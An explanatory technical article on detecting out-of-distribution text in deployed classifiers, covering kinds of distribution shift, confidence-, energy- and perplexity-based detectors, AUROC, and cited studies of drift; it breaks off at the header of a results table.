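# Finding out-of-distribution text in deployed classifiers: automated detectors and interactive exploration tools

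## What it means for a text to be out of distribution

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and political scientists use them to find reports of protests in news archives. To build one, developers collect texts with known labels and adjust a neural network until its outputs match those labels. They then run it on new texts, assuming that these resemble the old ones. This assumption often fails because customers raise new subjects or texts start arriving from another source. Researchers call text that resembles the training data in-distribution (ID) and text from a different source or distribution out-of-distribution (OOD).

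Developers can use two kinds of software to find OOD text once a classifier is deployed. Automated detectors score each incoming text by how different it looks from the training data. Interactive tools, such as *DEEPLENS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023), group the flagged texts and highlight words in them so that a person can see what has arrived. Many of these tools use numbers that the classifier computes while choosing a label.

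### From words to class probabilities

A modern classifier splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers of a neural network. This produces a single vector, often several hundred numbers long, that represents the whole text. These numbers are the text's hidden features, and the vector is also called a representation or embedding. Training determines what each number means, and it tends to give nearby vectors to texts that need the same label. A last layer turns the hidden features into one number per class, called a logit. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier as two functions, a feature extractor followed by a classification layer.

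A formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, it reads:

probability of class i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a classifier sorts news into sport, politics and business, and the sentence "The striker signed a two-year contract" produces logits of 2.0, 0.1 and 1.0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.11 and 2.72, which add up to 11.21. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.66 for sport, 0.10 for politics and 0.24 for business. The classifier labels the sentence as sport, and the probability of that class, 0.66, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

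Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, even when the text is a lasagne recipe and the classes are sport, politics and business. The classifier has no output for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three doesn't change the probabilities. A high MSP therefore means that one class fits much better than the others, but it's possible that none of them fits at all. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. It may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog happens to share some of the features that separate trucks from cars.

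### Covariate shift and concept shift

Formally, texts x and their labels y follow a joint probability distribution p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x), where p(x) describes how often each text occurs and p(y|x) describes which label is right for a given text. Either factor can change after training. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers were using several names for the same change and the same name for several changes, and proposed standard definitions. Covariate shift is a change in p(x) only, and concept shift is a change in p(y|x) only.

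*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides a clear example of covariate shift. RVL-CDIP is a standard collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés, all from the archives of American tobacco litigation. Larson and Leach gathered 1,002 pages from other sources, most of them recent, that belong to the same categories but read and look different.

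In concept shift, the correct label for a text changes while the text stays the same. An example is a news note about dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, included such pickets in its 2021 definition of protest but excluded them in its 2024 edition. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had three large language models label the same 3,249 texts under both definitions. All three models labeled the nurses' picket a protest under the 2021 definition but not under the 2024 one. For one of the models, Gemma 4 31B, the share of texts labeled as protests fell from 68.6% to 61.3%. These labels come from models, not from the Consortium's own coders.

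A detector that looks only at the texts cannot find concept shift. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight but the incoming pictures stay the same. Detecting concept shift requires newly labeled texts, or at least knowing that the labeling codebook has changed.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only for problems in which the input determines the label. When the label produces the input, as a disease produces the symptoms a patient describes, they call the corresponding change prior probability shift, meaning a change in how common each class is. They also note that both factors can change at once, which in 2012 they considered impossible to solve.

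How different a text must be to count as OOD is a matter of convention. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with photographs brightened in steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but no step marks the point where the pictures stop being in-distribution (ID). The same problem arises with text, since reviews of television series are close to film reviews and reviews of novels are a little further off. Researchers usually avoid the problem by counting held-out texts from the training dataset as ID and texts from another dataset as OOD, whatever the individual texts are like.

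### Background features and semantic features

Covariate and concept shift both assume that each text has a right label somewhere on the list. A deployed classifier also meets texts for which the list has no label. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, therefore divide OOD text in a different way, which Song and colleagues adopted for DeepLens. They suppose that any representation φ(x) of a text splits into two separate parts, semantic features φ_s(x) and background features φ_b(x). The semantic features are the ones that bear on the label, such as words of praise in a review. The background features, such as genre or style, do not. In symbols:

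- φ(x) = [φ_s(x); φ_b(x)]
- p(x) = p(φ_s(x)) p(φ_b(x))
- p(φ_b(x) | y) = p(φ_b(x)) for every label y
- p(φ_s(x) | y) ≠ p(φ_s(x))

The second line makes the two parts independent of each other. The third makes the background independent of the label, so knowing that a review is positive gives no information about its genre.

Background shift is a change in the background features φ_b. It occurs, for example, when a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews is applied to GoodReads book reviews, where "book" replaces "movie" but "best" and "beautifully" still indicate a positive review. Semantic shift is a change in the semantic features φ_s, typically because the text belongs to a class not seen in training, as when a dialogue system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers.

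If the two parts are also independent within each class, then by Bayes' rule p(y|x) is proportional to p(φ_b(x)|y) p(φ_s(x)|y) p(y). Under the independence assumption, the background term has the same value for every label, so it cancels, and p(y|x) depends only on the semantic features. An ideal classifier would therefore be equally confident about a book review and a film review with the same words of praise. This is the reasoning behind Arora and colleagues' finding that detectors based on model confidence do better on semantic shift, while those based on a language model's probabilities do better on background shift.

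In real language, a change of subject can also change which words reveal the label. "Predictable" is praise for a car's steering but a complaint about a plot. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the two shifts may happen together, but they sort each case by whichever is more prominent and assume disjoint parts for simplicity. One of their test cases mixes the two. The datasets SNLI and RTE are both for natural language inference, in which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, but RTE draws its sentences from another domain and uses two labels where SNLI has three. Arora and colleagues classed the pair as background shift. A mixture can be easier to detect than one shift alone. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers trained on photographs and found sketches of unseen classes easier to detect than photographs of unseen classes.

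Semantic shift is also easy to confuse with concept shift, and Song and colleagues at one point treat the two as equivalent. Larson and Leach rightly keep them apart. The nurses' picket has a correct label under either edition of the codebook, whereas the booking system has no correct label for the request for meal vouchers. Even identifying an unseen class requires written definitions of the known ones. RVL-CDIP came without them, and Larson and Leach report that later researchers used receipts and business cards as OOD examples although the collection already contains receipts under "budget" and business cards under "resume".

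### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector gives each text an OOD score s(x), which is higher for text that is more likely to be OOD, and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. DeepLens uses s(x) = 1 − MSP, which gives the sentence about the striker a score of 0.34. Arora and colleagues give OOD text low scores instead, and negating their scores converts them to this convention.

If three ID texts have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD texts have scores of 0.3 and 0.6, no threshold classifies all five correctly. A threshold of 0.25 flags both OOD texts but also the ID text at 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 avoids that false alarm but misses the OOD text at 0.3.

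AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the texts, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD text scores higher than a random ID text, with a tie counting as half. The example has three ID texts and two OOD texts, which make six pairs. The OOD text at 0.6 scores higher than all three ID texts. The one at 0.3 scores higher than those at 0.1 and 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.4. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots the share of OOD texts caught against the share of ID texts wrongly flagged as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

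A classifier can have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold a developer has to choose. Larson and Leach tested 13 document classifiers on their 1,002 newer pages and on 2,915 pages that fit none of the 16 categories, such as court filings and sheet music. The highest AUROC was 87%, but with the threshold set to keep 95% of the pages that fit a category, even the best classifier accepted 59.5% of the out-of-category pages.

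AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare OOD text is. If 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are OOD, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the in-distribution texts will flag 585 texts. Someone has to review all of these, and fewer than one in six is OOD.

### Foreign, misclassified and nameable

Someone looking through those texts may want to know three things: whether a text is unlike the training data, whether the classifier will get it wrong, and what kind of text it is. Even in simple cases, answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The table gives four invented examples for a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

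| Text | Foreign? | Misclassified? | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review that praises the acting | No | No | Film review |
| Film review whose praise is sarcastic | No | Yes, if the classifier misses the sarcasm | Sarcastic film review |
| Warm review of a restaurant | Yes | No | Restaurant review |
| Parking notice | Yes (semantic shift) | Yes, since neither label fits | Parking notice |

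Arora and colleagues tested a real case like the restaurant review by training a sentiment classifier on IMDB film reviews and running it on Yelp reviews of businesses. A simple word-counting model trained on examples of both separated them with an AUROC of 100%. Yet the classifier labelled 95.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, 0.1 percentage points below its accuracy on IMDB. A perfect OOD detector would have withheld all those correct answers and let through the 4.5% of IMDB reviews that the classifier got wrong.

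Guérin and colleagues argue from this mismatch that OOD detection is an unreliable stand-in for error detection. They call an input out of model scope when the classifier labels it wrongly, and they argue that people who monitor a classifier for safety want to catch exactly these inputs. OOD detection instead rejects foreign inputs that the classifier labels correctly and accepts familiar ones that it mislabels. A foreign input is certain to be mislabeled only when it belongs to a class the classifier never saw in training. After experiments with 27 OOD image datasets, they concluded that excellent OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly objects that researchers say they aim to catch wrong predictions but then test how well their methods detect shifts in the data. According to *From Misclassifications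 to Outliers* (2026), evaluations still mostly treat error detection and OOD detection separately.

The argument is persuasive for testing a detector, since a benchmark comes with labels and anyone can count the errors. It is weaker once the classifier is in use, because nobody has labels for the incoming texts and their difference from the training data is one of the few warning signs available. A developer may also want to know about texts from a new kind of customer, even if the classifier still handles them correctly.

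Detectors do not directly measure whether a text comes from a different distribution either. Li and colleagues point out that a low MSP reflects doubt about which known label to choose, and that a large distance between hidden features reflects an unusual representation. For a classifier trained on MultiNLI, another inference dataset, they set thresholds that accepted 95% of its ID texts, and more than 95% of the texts from SNLI passed as well. Detector scores also depend partly on whether the classifier labels an input correctly. In the image experiments of *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), every detector separated OOD inputs more easily from ID inputs that the classifier got right than from ID inputs that it got wrong.

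A score can't identify what kind of text has arrived, because two texts with a score of 0.6 may have nothing in common. Song and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of people who work with such models and found that these people wanted to know why a sample looked foreign and what types of foreign data there were. The type affects what a developer does next. Restaurant reviews may need only an accuracy check, requests for meal vouchers may need a new class, and parking notices suggest a fault somewhere upstream. An OOD type is a kind of foreign text that a person can name, as in these examples. The usual benchmarks record only the dataset each text came from, not its OOD type. Yelp covers many sorts of business, so even if a detector correctly flagged every Yelp review, someone would still have to find out whether the new texts were about restaurants, dentists or garages.

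## Why deployed text classifiers get worse when the text changes

Developers would like a classifier to have a low expected error over all the texts it will ever meet. Nobody can compute that, so training minimizes the average error on the labeled examples instead. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, explains the condition under which the substitute works. For n training examples, training reduces this quantity:

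training loss = [loss(x₁, y₁) + … + loss(xₙ, yₙ)] / n

A classifier with a low loss on enough training examples will probably have a low error on new texts from the same distribution. It may also do well on texts from another distribution, but the low training loss doesn't assure that.

An average also gives little weight to kinds of text that are rare in the training data, and Michel lists poor results on such text among the common failures of language models. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of ordinary reviews correctly but only 60% of reviews in heavy dialect, which make up one review in twenty. Its overall accuracy is about 93%. If dialect reviews grow to three in ten, accuracy falls to 84.5%, even though the classifier has not changed.

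### Classes missing from the list

A classifier always mislabels texts from classes it wasn't trained on, like the request for meal vouchers. For the news experiment in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on the five most frequent categories of HuffPost articles and then gave it articles from the other 36.

If a share u of incoming texts belongs to classes missing from the training data, and the classifier labels a share a of the rest correctly, its overall accuracy is (1 − u) × a. If a is 95% and u is 10%, overall accuracy is 85.5%. More training examples for the known classes can raise a, but even if a reached 100%, overall accuracy would be only 90%.

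The wrong labels may also be concentrated in one class. A news classifier with the classes sport, politics and business will tend to assign recipes to whichever class has the most similar hidden features. If that class is business, a researcher who counts business articles each month will mistake the recipes for an increase in business news.

### Cues that stop predicting the label

A classifier can use any feature that correlates with a label in the training data, even one unrelated to the label's meaning. Such a feature stops helping the classifier when the correlation no longer holds in new text.

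Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, found a likely example while training classifiers to tell machine-written passages in scientific papers from human ones. They had 15 language models rewrite passages. For four of these models, one at a time, they left the model's text out of training and tested the classifier on it. One version of the classifier read LaTeX source, the typesetting code mathematicians write in, and another read a picture of the finished page. On proofs from the left-out models, the share of machine-written passages caught fell by 11.0 percentage points for the source version and 6.8 points for the picture version. They suspect that the source version relied partly on markup habits, such as which of two equivalent codes opens a formula. These habits differ between language models and don't show on the finished page.

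*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) gives a similar explanation. It tested trained classifiers on text from DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released after the training data was collected. The results were uneven, which the paper attributes to patterns specific to each training dataset.

Words can also change their meaning. "Gammon", a cut of ham, became an insult in British politics. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hatevolution* that hate speech classifiers miss the insult because they rely on the older sense, which is more common in their training data. A change of policy has a similar effect. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) write in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that the safety classifiers companies deploy alongside language models often fail because they apply the policy they learned in training instead of the one the company wants.

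Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of this problem, though it modeled counts of search queries, not texts. Starting in 2008, Google estimated current flu activity from how often people made searches that had tracked flu in past seasons. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates for the United States reached about twice the official figures because searches no longer tracked illness as they had before.

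### New words and unfamiliar style

A classifier splits a new word into tokens already in its vocabulary. "Doomscrolling" might become "doom" and "scrolling", each with its own associations. To measure the effect of new words, Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences from Reddit and replaced one word in each with a word coined between 2020 and 2023, keeping the meaning the same. A reliable classifier should give both versions the same label. Six of the 20 models they tested changed their label on more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o did so on 9.4% and Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, on 2.9%. Larger models did not always change fewer labels. The large version of FLAN-Alpaca changed 4.0% and the extra-large version 14.1%. New words built from old ones, like "doomscrolling", caused the most changes on average.

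If a classifier's label changes when the text changes, that isn't always a new error, since the first label may have been wrong. An unchanged label is also little evidence that the classifier works well. OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, never changed its label because it gave every sentence the same one.

A text's style can cause a classifier to mislabel it even when all the words are familiar. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, trained a classifier to recognize machine-written text, using news, encyclopedia entries and scientific abstracts as the human examples. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of human-written passages from research papers. On inspection, many of these had the highly structured, predictable phrasing common in scientific prose. Even the modest change from the abstracts in the training set to full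 paragraphs may have contributed to these errors.

### Wrong answers with high confidence

Such errors would be easier to find if the classifier were always unsure about them. The formula in its last layer explains why it often isn't. With two classes, softmax depends on a single weighted sum of the hidden features z, written w·z + b:

probability of the first class = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

A sum of 3 gives the first class a probability of 95%, and a sum of −3 gives the second class 95%. Confidence is low only when the sum is close to zero. If a change in the text moves the sum from 3 to −3, the label flips but the confidence stays at 95%.

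In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this by training a toxicity classifier on embeddings of comments from news sites, then adding random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, close to guessing, while mean confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. In 72% of the errors, confidence was above 80%.

The texts never changed, so the experiment shows what can happen under the formula but gives little evidence of how real comments drift. The noise was also larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest when they equate a noise level of 0.02 with a turn of about one degree. Random noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and turns the embedding by roughly 30 degrees.

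Real comments show a milder form of the same problem. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on earlier comments from the Civil Comments collection and ran it on 6,500 comments from 2017. Attacks on people's identity were 3.3 percentage points more common in the 2017 comments. The share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier rose by 1.2 percentage points. The mean entropy of its predictions rose by only 0.0065 bits, on a scale from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 for an even split. The share of comments it labeled toxic also hardly changed, so someone watching only its outputs would not have noticed the problem.

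The classifier may have missed more toxic comments partly because the later sample contained a larger share of them. It still caught 84.5% of the toxic comments, close to the 85% that Xin and colleagues aimed for when they set its threshold.

A classifier did become less confident when the text changed more drastically. Xin and colleagues also trained a classifier on the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, a set of hate speech examples collected to be hard for classifiers. Missed toxic texts rose from 2.8% to 15.9% of all texts, accuracy was only 55.7%, and mean entropy rose by 0.22 bits.

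### How far accuracy falls

The change in accuracy varies widely between pairs of sources. Arora and colleagues measured it for 12 pairs of datasets in sentiment classification and natural language inference. Accuracy fell in nine pairs and rose in three. The table gives results for six of the pairs, in percent. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on the new source. SST-2 consists of short extracts from film reviews.

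| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on own source | Accuracy on new source | Change in points | Classifier trained on new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RTE | 90.1 | 67.5 | −22.6 | 75.1 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 90.1 | 77.9 | −12.2 | 84.8 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.2 | 88.9 | −9.3 | 93.8 |
| MultiNLI | RTE | 84.8 | 76.5 | −8.3 | 75.1 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 95.5 | 95.4 | −0.1 | 98.2 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 93.8 | 94.4 | +0.6 | 98.2 |

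The fall from SNLI to RTE occurred even though Arora and colleagues made scoring easier by counting "neutral" and "contradiction" as the same answer, to match RTE's two labels. The largest rise, 6.9 points, was from RTE to SNLI.

A classifier's accuracy can change on new texts because they differ from its training data, because they are harder or easier to classify, or both. The last column helps separate these effects. The classifier trained on MultiNLI lost 8.3 points on RTE but still did slightly better there than the classifier trained on RTE, so most of its loss seems to come from the difficulty of RTE. The classifier trained on SST-2 gained 0.6 points on Yelp but was 3.8 points behind the one trained on Yelp. The difference from its training data did lower its accuracy, but the Yelp reviews were easier to classify, which hid the loss.

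The last column is often the more useful comparison for a developer deciding what to do, because it estimates how much retraining could help. When the gap is two or three points, as it is for IMDB and Yelp, labeling new reviews may not be worth the expense, even if many out-of-distribution reviews are arriving.

### Shifts among real users

Researchers chose those datasets and paired them up. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured shifts that arose among the users of a deployed system. They took 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, a record of conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 in which people got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They divided the prompts in three ways:

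- by time, into 12 successive periods
- by user group, according to how early people started and how much they wrote
- by place, into nine regions such as California, Paris and Tokyo

Seegmiller and Preum trained on prompts from one part and tested on prompts from another, which gave 192 settings. They fine-tuned three base language models on each of the 27 training sets in these settings, for a total of 81 models.

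The main measure of each shift's size was a score called MAUVE. It is computed by converting each prompt into an embedding, clustering the embeddings and comparing how two collections of prompts are distributed across the clusters. A score near 1 means the two distributions are similar, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap. Random samples from all of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

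To measure how much the shift hurt performance, they trained a second model for each setting on prompts from the same part of the data as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table gives the results for the model trained on the other part of the data. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Kind of shift | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
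|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss of 73% for generative models, meaning that the models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons to a model trained on data like the test data, not that their accuracy fell by 73%. Generative models write answers instead of choosing from a list of labels, so the results apply to classifiers only indirectly.

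Still, these results suggest that the size of a shift is not a reliable guide to how much performance a model loses. Text from different user groups differed least by MAUVE, yet models lost performance almost as often between user groups as between places. In the time settings, both the shift and the performance loss grew as the gap between the training and test periods widened.

The loss rate is much lower for changes over time partly because of how the comparison was designed. In those settings, the second model learned from all periods up to the test period, including the early ones used to train the first model. For user groups and places, the two models learned from separate populations.

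### Drift over months and years

The clearest sign that old training data are making a classifier worse is that it recovers after retraining. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier that predicts engagement with Stack Exchange questions over 52 weeks. A version trained once at the start got gradually worse at ranking the questions. A version retrained every quarter stayed more accurate, and its accuracy jumped after each retraining. Both versions ranked the same questions each week, so harder questions can't explain the difference. But the retrained version's training set also grew over time, which may account for some of its advantage.

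Hate speech classifiers have a reputation for getting worse especially quickly over time. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance on texts written long before or after the training data. At first glance, the yearly figures from Di Bonaventura and colleagues seem to fit this pattern. They ran their 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and calculated F1 for the hateful class, a score that combines the share of "hateful" labels that are correct with the share of hateful posts that the model finds. For GPT-4o, the best model overall, F1 fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Perspective API went from 0.49 to 0.44, with a low of 0.35 in 2018 and a high of 0.51 in 2021.

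But the mix of posts also changed. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, appears to have labeled every post non-hateful, and judging by its scores, the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. When hateful posts become rarer, false alarms make up more of what a classifier flags, so F1 falls even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 error rates on both classes, the new mix alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63. That accounts for most of the decline, so changes in language explain only a small part.

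### Classifiers of machine-written text

Software that recognizes machine-written text has to handle text that changes with every new language model. These programs are usually called detectors, but they are ordinary two-label classifiers and do not measure whether a text is OOD.

A classifier's accuracy can drop modestly when text comes from a language model that was not in its training data. Kristanto and colleagues trained their classifier on text from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. It correctly labeled 90.1% of new GPT-3.5 texts, 87.5% of GPT-4 texts and 86.8% of Claude 3 Opus texts. Accuracy fell much further, to 73.1%, on machine-written texts that a paraphrasing program had reworded.

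A new subject can hurt a classifier more than a new language model does. Pangram 4, a leading commercial detector of machine-written text, caught over 99% of such text in its maker's own evaluation, which left out mathematical prompts. Huang and colleagues tested it on scientific passages written by five frontier models, using text extracted from PDFs. It caught 69.4% of the ordinary prose and 32.4% of the proofs. It wrongly flagged only one human-written passage, so almost all of its errors were misses.

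Much of this loss came from the threshold. When Huang and colleagues reset it to allow false alarms on 0.1% of human passages, Pangram 4 caught 65.6% of the machine-written proofs. Its scores still separated many of these proofs from human ones, but the original threshold was wrong for this material. They chose the new threshold on the same human passages they used for testing, which may slightly inflate the result. Their own text-based classifier, trained on scientific passages, caught 87.7% of the proofs at the same false-alarm rate. Machine-written proofs therefore contain traces of their origin that a classifier can learn from suitable examples.

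Performance fell less in the other direction, from scientific to general text. The classifier trained on scientific passages caught more than 99% of machine-written texts in two general collections and 82.3% in a third.

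## Detectors based on model confidence and on language-model probability

Developers can often build a first detector from models they already have. A classifier produces a probability for its chosen label, and a language model assigns a probability to any text. Either probability can serve as an out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Researchers still compare new detectors with these two, although each misses kinds of text that the other tends to catch.

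### Maximum softmax probability

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to find both misclassified and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The OOD score is s(x) = 1 − MSP.

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 0.3. If the classifier gives a text the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the score is 0.03 and the detector accepts the text. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the score is 0.55 and the detector flags it. With K classes, the top probability can't fall below 1/K, so the highest possible score is 0.5 with two classes and 0.67 with three. A threshold that suits one classifier may therefore not suit another.

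Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading these probabilities as literal confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. The detector can still work as long as OOD inputs get lower probabilities than ID inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one classifier on 15 of the 20 subjects in a collection of newsgroup posts, and MSP separated the known subjects from the other five with an AUROC of 75%. For Reuters news stories, with 40 known subjects and 12 unseen ones, the AUROC was 95%.

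Li and colleagues point out that some ID texts also get low probabilities because they are ambiguous. A film review that praises the acting and condemns the plot may get 0.5 for each label. That gives it the highest OOD score a two-class detector can produce, even if the training data contain hundreds of reviews like it.

### Temperature scaling and energy scores

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions with 80% confidence are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks are usually too confident. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1.

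Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. The sentence about the striker had logits of 2.0, 0.1 and 1.0 and a top probability of 0.66. With T = 2, the top probability falls to 0.50, but the label stays the same because the division doesn't change the order of the logits. Developers choose T on held-out labeled texts from the same distribution as the training data.

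Temperature scaling is of limited help in OOD detection. With two classes, it changes the MSP scores but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same. With three or more classes, the order can change. A temperature that suits ID text may also be wrong for OOD text. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier findings that calibration gets worse when the distribution shifts.

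Softmax also discards information, because it ignores the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep that information in a score called energy:

E(x) = −T × log(e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

With T = 1, the striker sentence has an energy of −log(11.21), or −2.42. Adding ten to all three logits would leave the softmax probabilities unchanged but lower the energy to −12.42. Higher energy suggests OOD input, since training tends to raise the correct label's logit for in-distribution inputs. Liu and colleagues show an in-distribution image and an OOD image with almost the same top probability (1.00 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

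The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the energy plus the top logit. Out-of-distribution inputs tend to have higher energy but a lower top logit, so these differences partly cancel in MSP.

Energy helps with text too, but only for some shifts. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) compared eight detectors on classifiers built from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. In six semantic shifts, the classifiers were trained on newsgroup posts about one broad area, such as computers, and tested on posts about another. Energy beat MSP in all six. From computers to politics, for example, the AUROC rose from 91.5% to 96.3%. In each of six background shifts between collections of reviews, energy scored 0.1 to 1.1 points lower than MSP. Like MSP, energy is computed from the logits, so it can't recover background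 information that the classifier has left out of them.

The detector in *TriScore* (2026) adjusts the score by first subtracting each class's average logit on ID inputs, because a classifier may favor some classes regardless of the input.

### Perplexity

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text of N tokens:

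perplexity(x) = exp(−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁ … x_(N−1))] / N)

If the three tokens of a text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 give a perplexity of 20. A detector with a threshold of 10 would flag the second text and accept the first.

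*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora et al.) gives the formula without the minus sign. This produces the reciprocals, 0.25 and 0.05, so a low value means OOD. The ranking of the texts from most to least OOD is unchanged.

Before using the detector, a developer fine-tunes the language model on in-distribution texts so that it assigns higher probability to similar texts. This step needs no labels, but the detector requires a second model alongside the classifier.

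Perplexity divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens, N. This matters because every extra token lowers the text's total probability, so a long in-distribution (ID) text can be less probable than a short OOD one. IMDB reviews are whole paragraphs, while SST-2 extracts are one or two sentences. When Arora and colleagues tested how well each score separated SST-2 from IMDB, with IMDB as the ID set, the AUROC was close to 0% for total probability and 96.9% for perplexity.

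### Why MSP misses background shift

Background features that are independent of the label cancel out of p(y | x), so they can't change an ideal classifier's confidence. Suppose certain words of praise have a probability of 0.08 in positive reviews and 0.02 in negative ones, and both labels are equally common. The positive label then has a probability of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02), or 0.8. Now suppose a film background has a probability of 0.01 and a restaurant background 0.0001. The background's probability multiplies the terms for both labels, so it cancels. The classifier's confidence is therefore 0.8 for a film review and a restaurant review with the same words of praise, and both get an OOD score of 0.2.

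The probability of the whole text, p(x) = p(φ_b) p(φ_s), is a hundred times smaller for the restaurant review. A language model estimates this probability, so its perplexity can reveal the change. But perplexity depends on everything in a text, so when only the semantic features change, ordinary variation in the background can hide the difference.

Arora and colleagues checked this reasoning on artificial data with 200 numerical features, for which they could calculate the ideal version of each detector. MSP improved as the semantic shift grew, but not as the background shift grew.

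Real text can come close to this ideal case. MultiNLI, one of the inference datasets, covers genres such as fiction, travel writing and telephone conversations. Arora and colleagues trained on each of five genres and treated the other four as OOD, which gave 20 pairs. MSP's AUROC ranged from 45.3% to 59.2%, close to guessing, while perplexity's ranged from 60.6% to 92.7%.

Yet MSP has detected some background shifts well. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB and used product reviews as OOD text, MSP reached an AUROC of 95%. Their classifier averaged word vectors, and its mean top probability on the product reviews was only 62%. It probably relied on wording common in film reviews and lost confidence without it. A classifier that copes well with a new background stays confident, so MSP detects little of the shift.

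A stronger classifier doesn't always make MSP worse, though. When Arora and colleagues switched to a larger RoBERTa, MSP detected Yelp reviews much better. They suspect the larger model had learned some background features.

### RoBERTa against GPT-2

In their main experiment, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared the two detectors on 14 pairs of datasets. They computed MSP with a RoBERTa classifier (110 million parameters) and perplexity with the language model GPT-2 (117 million), both fine-tuned on the ID texts. The table gives AUROC in percent for seven of the pairs. DBPedia consists of Wikipedia texts in 14 classes.

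| Shift | ID texts | OOD texts | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
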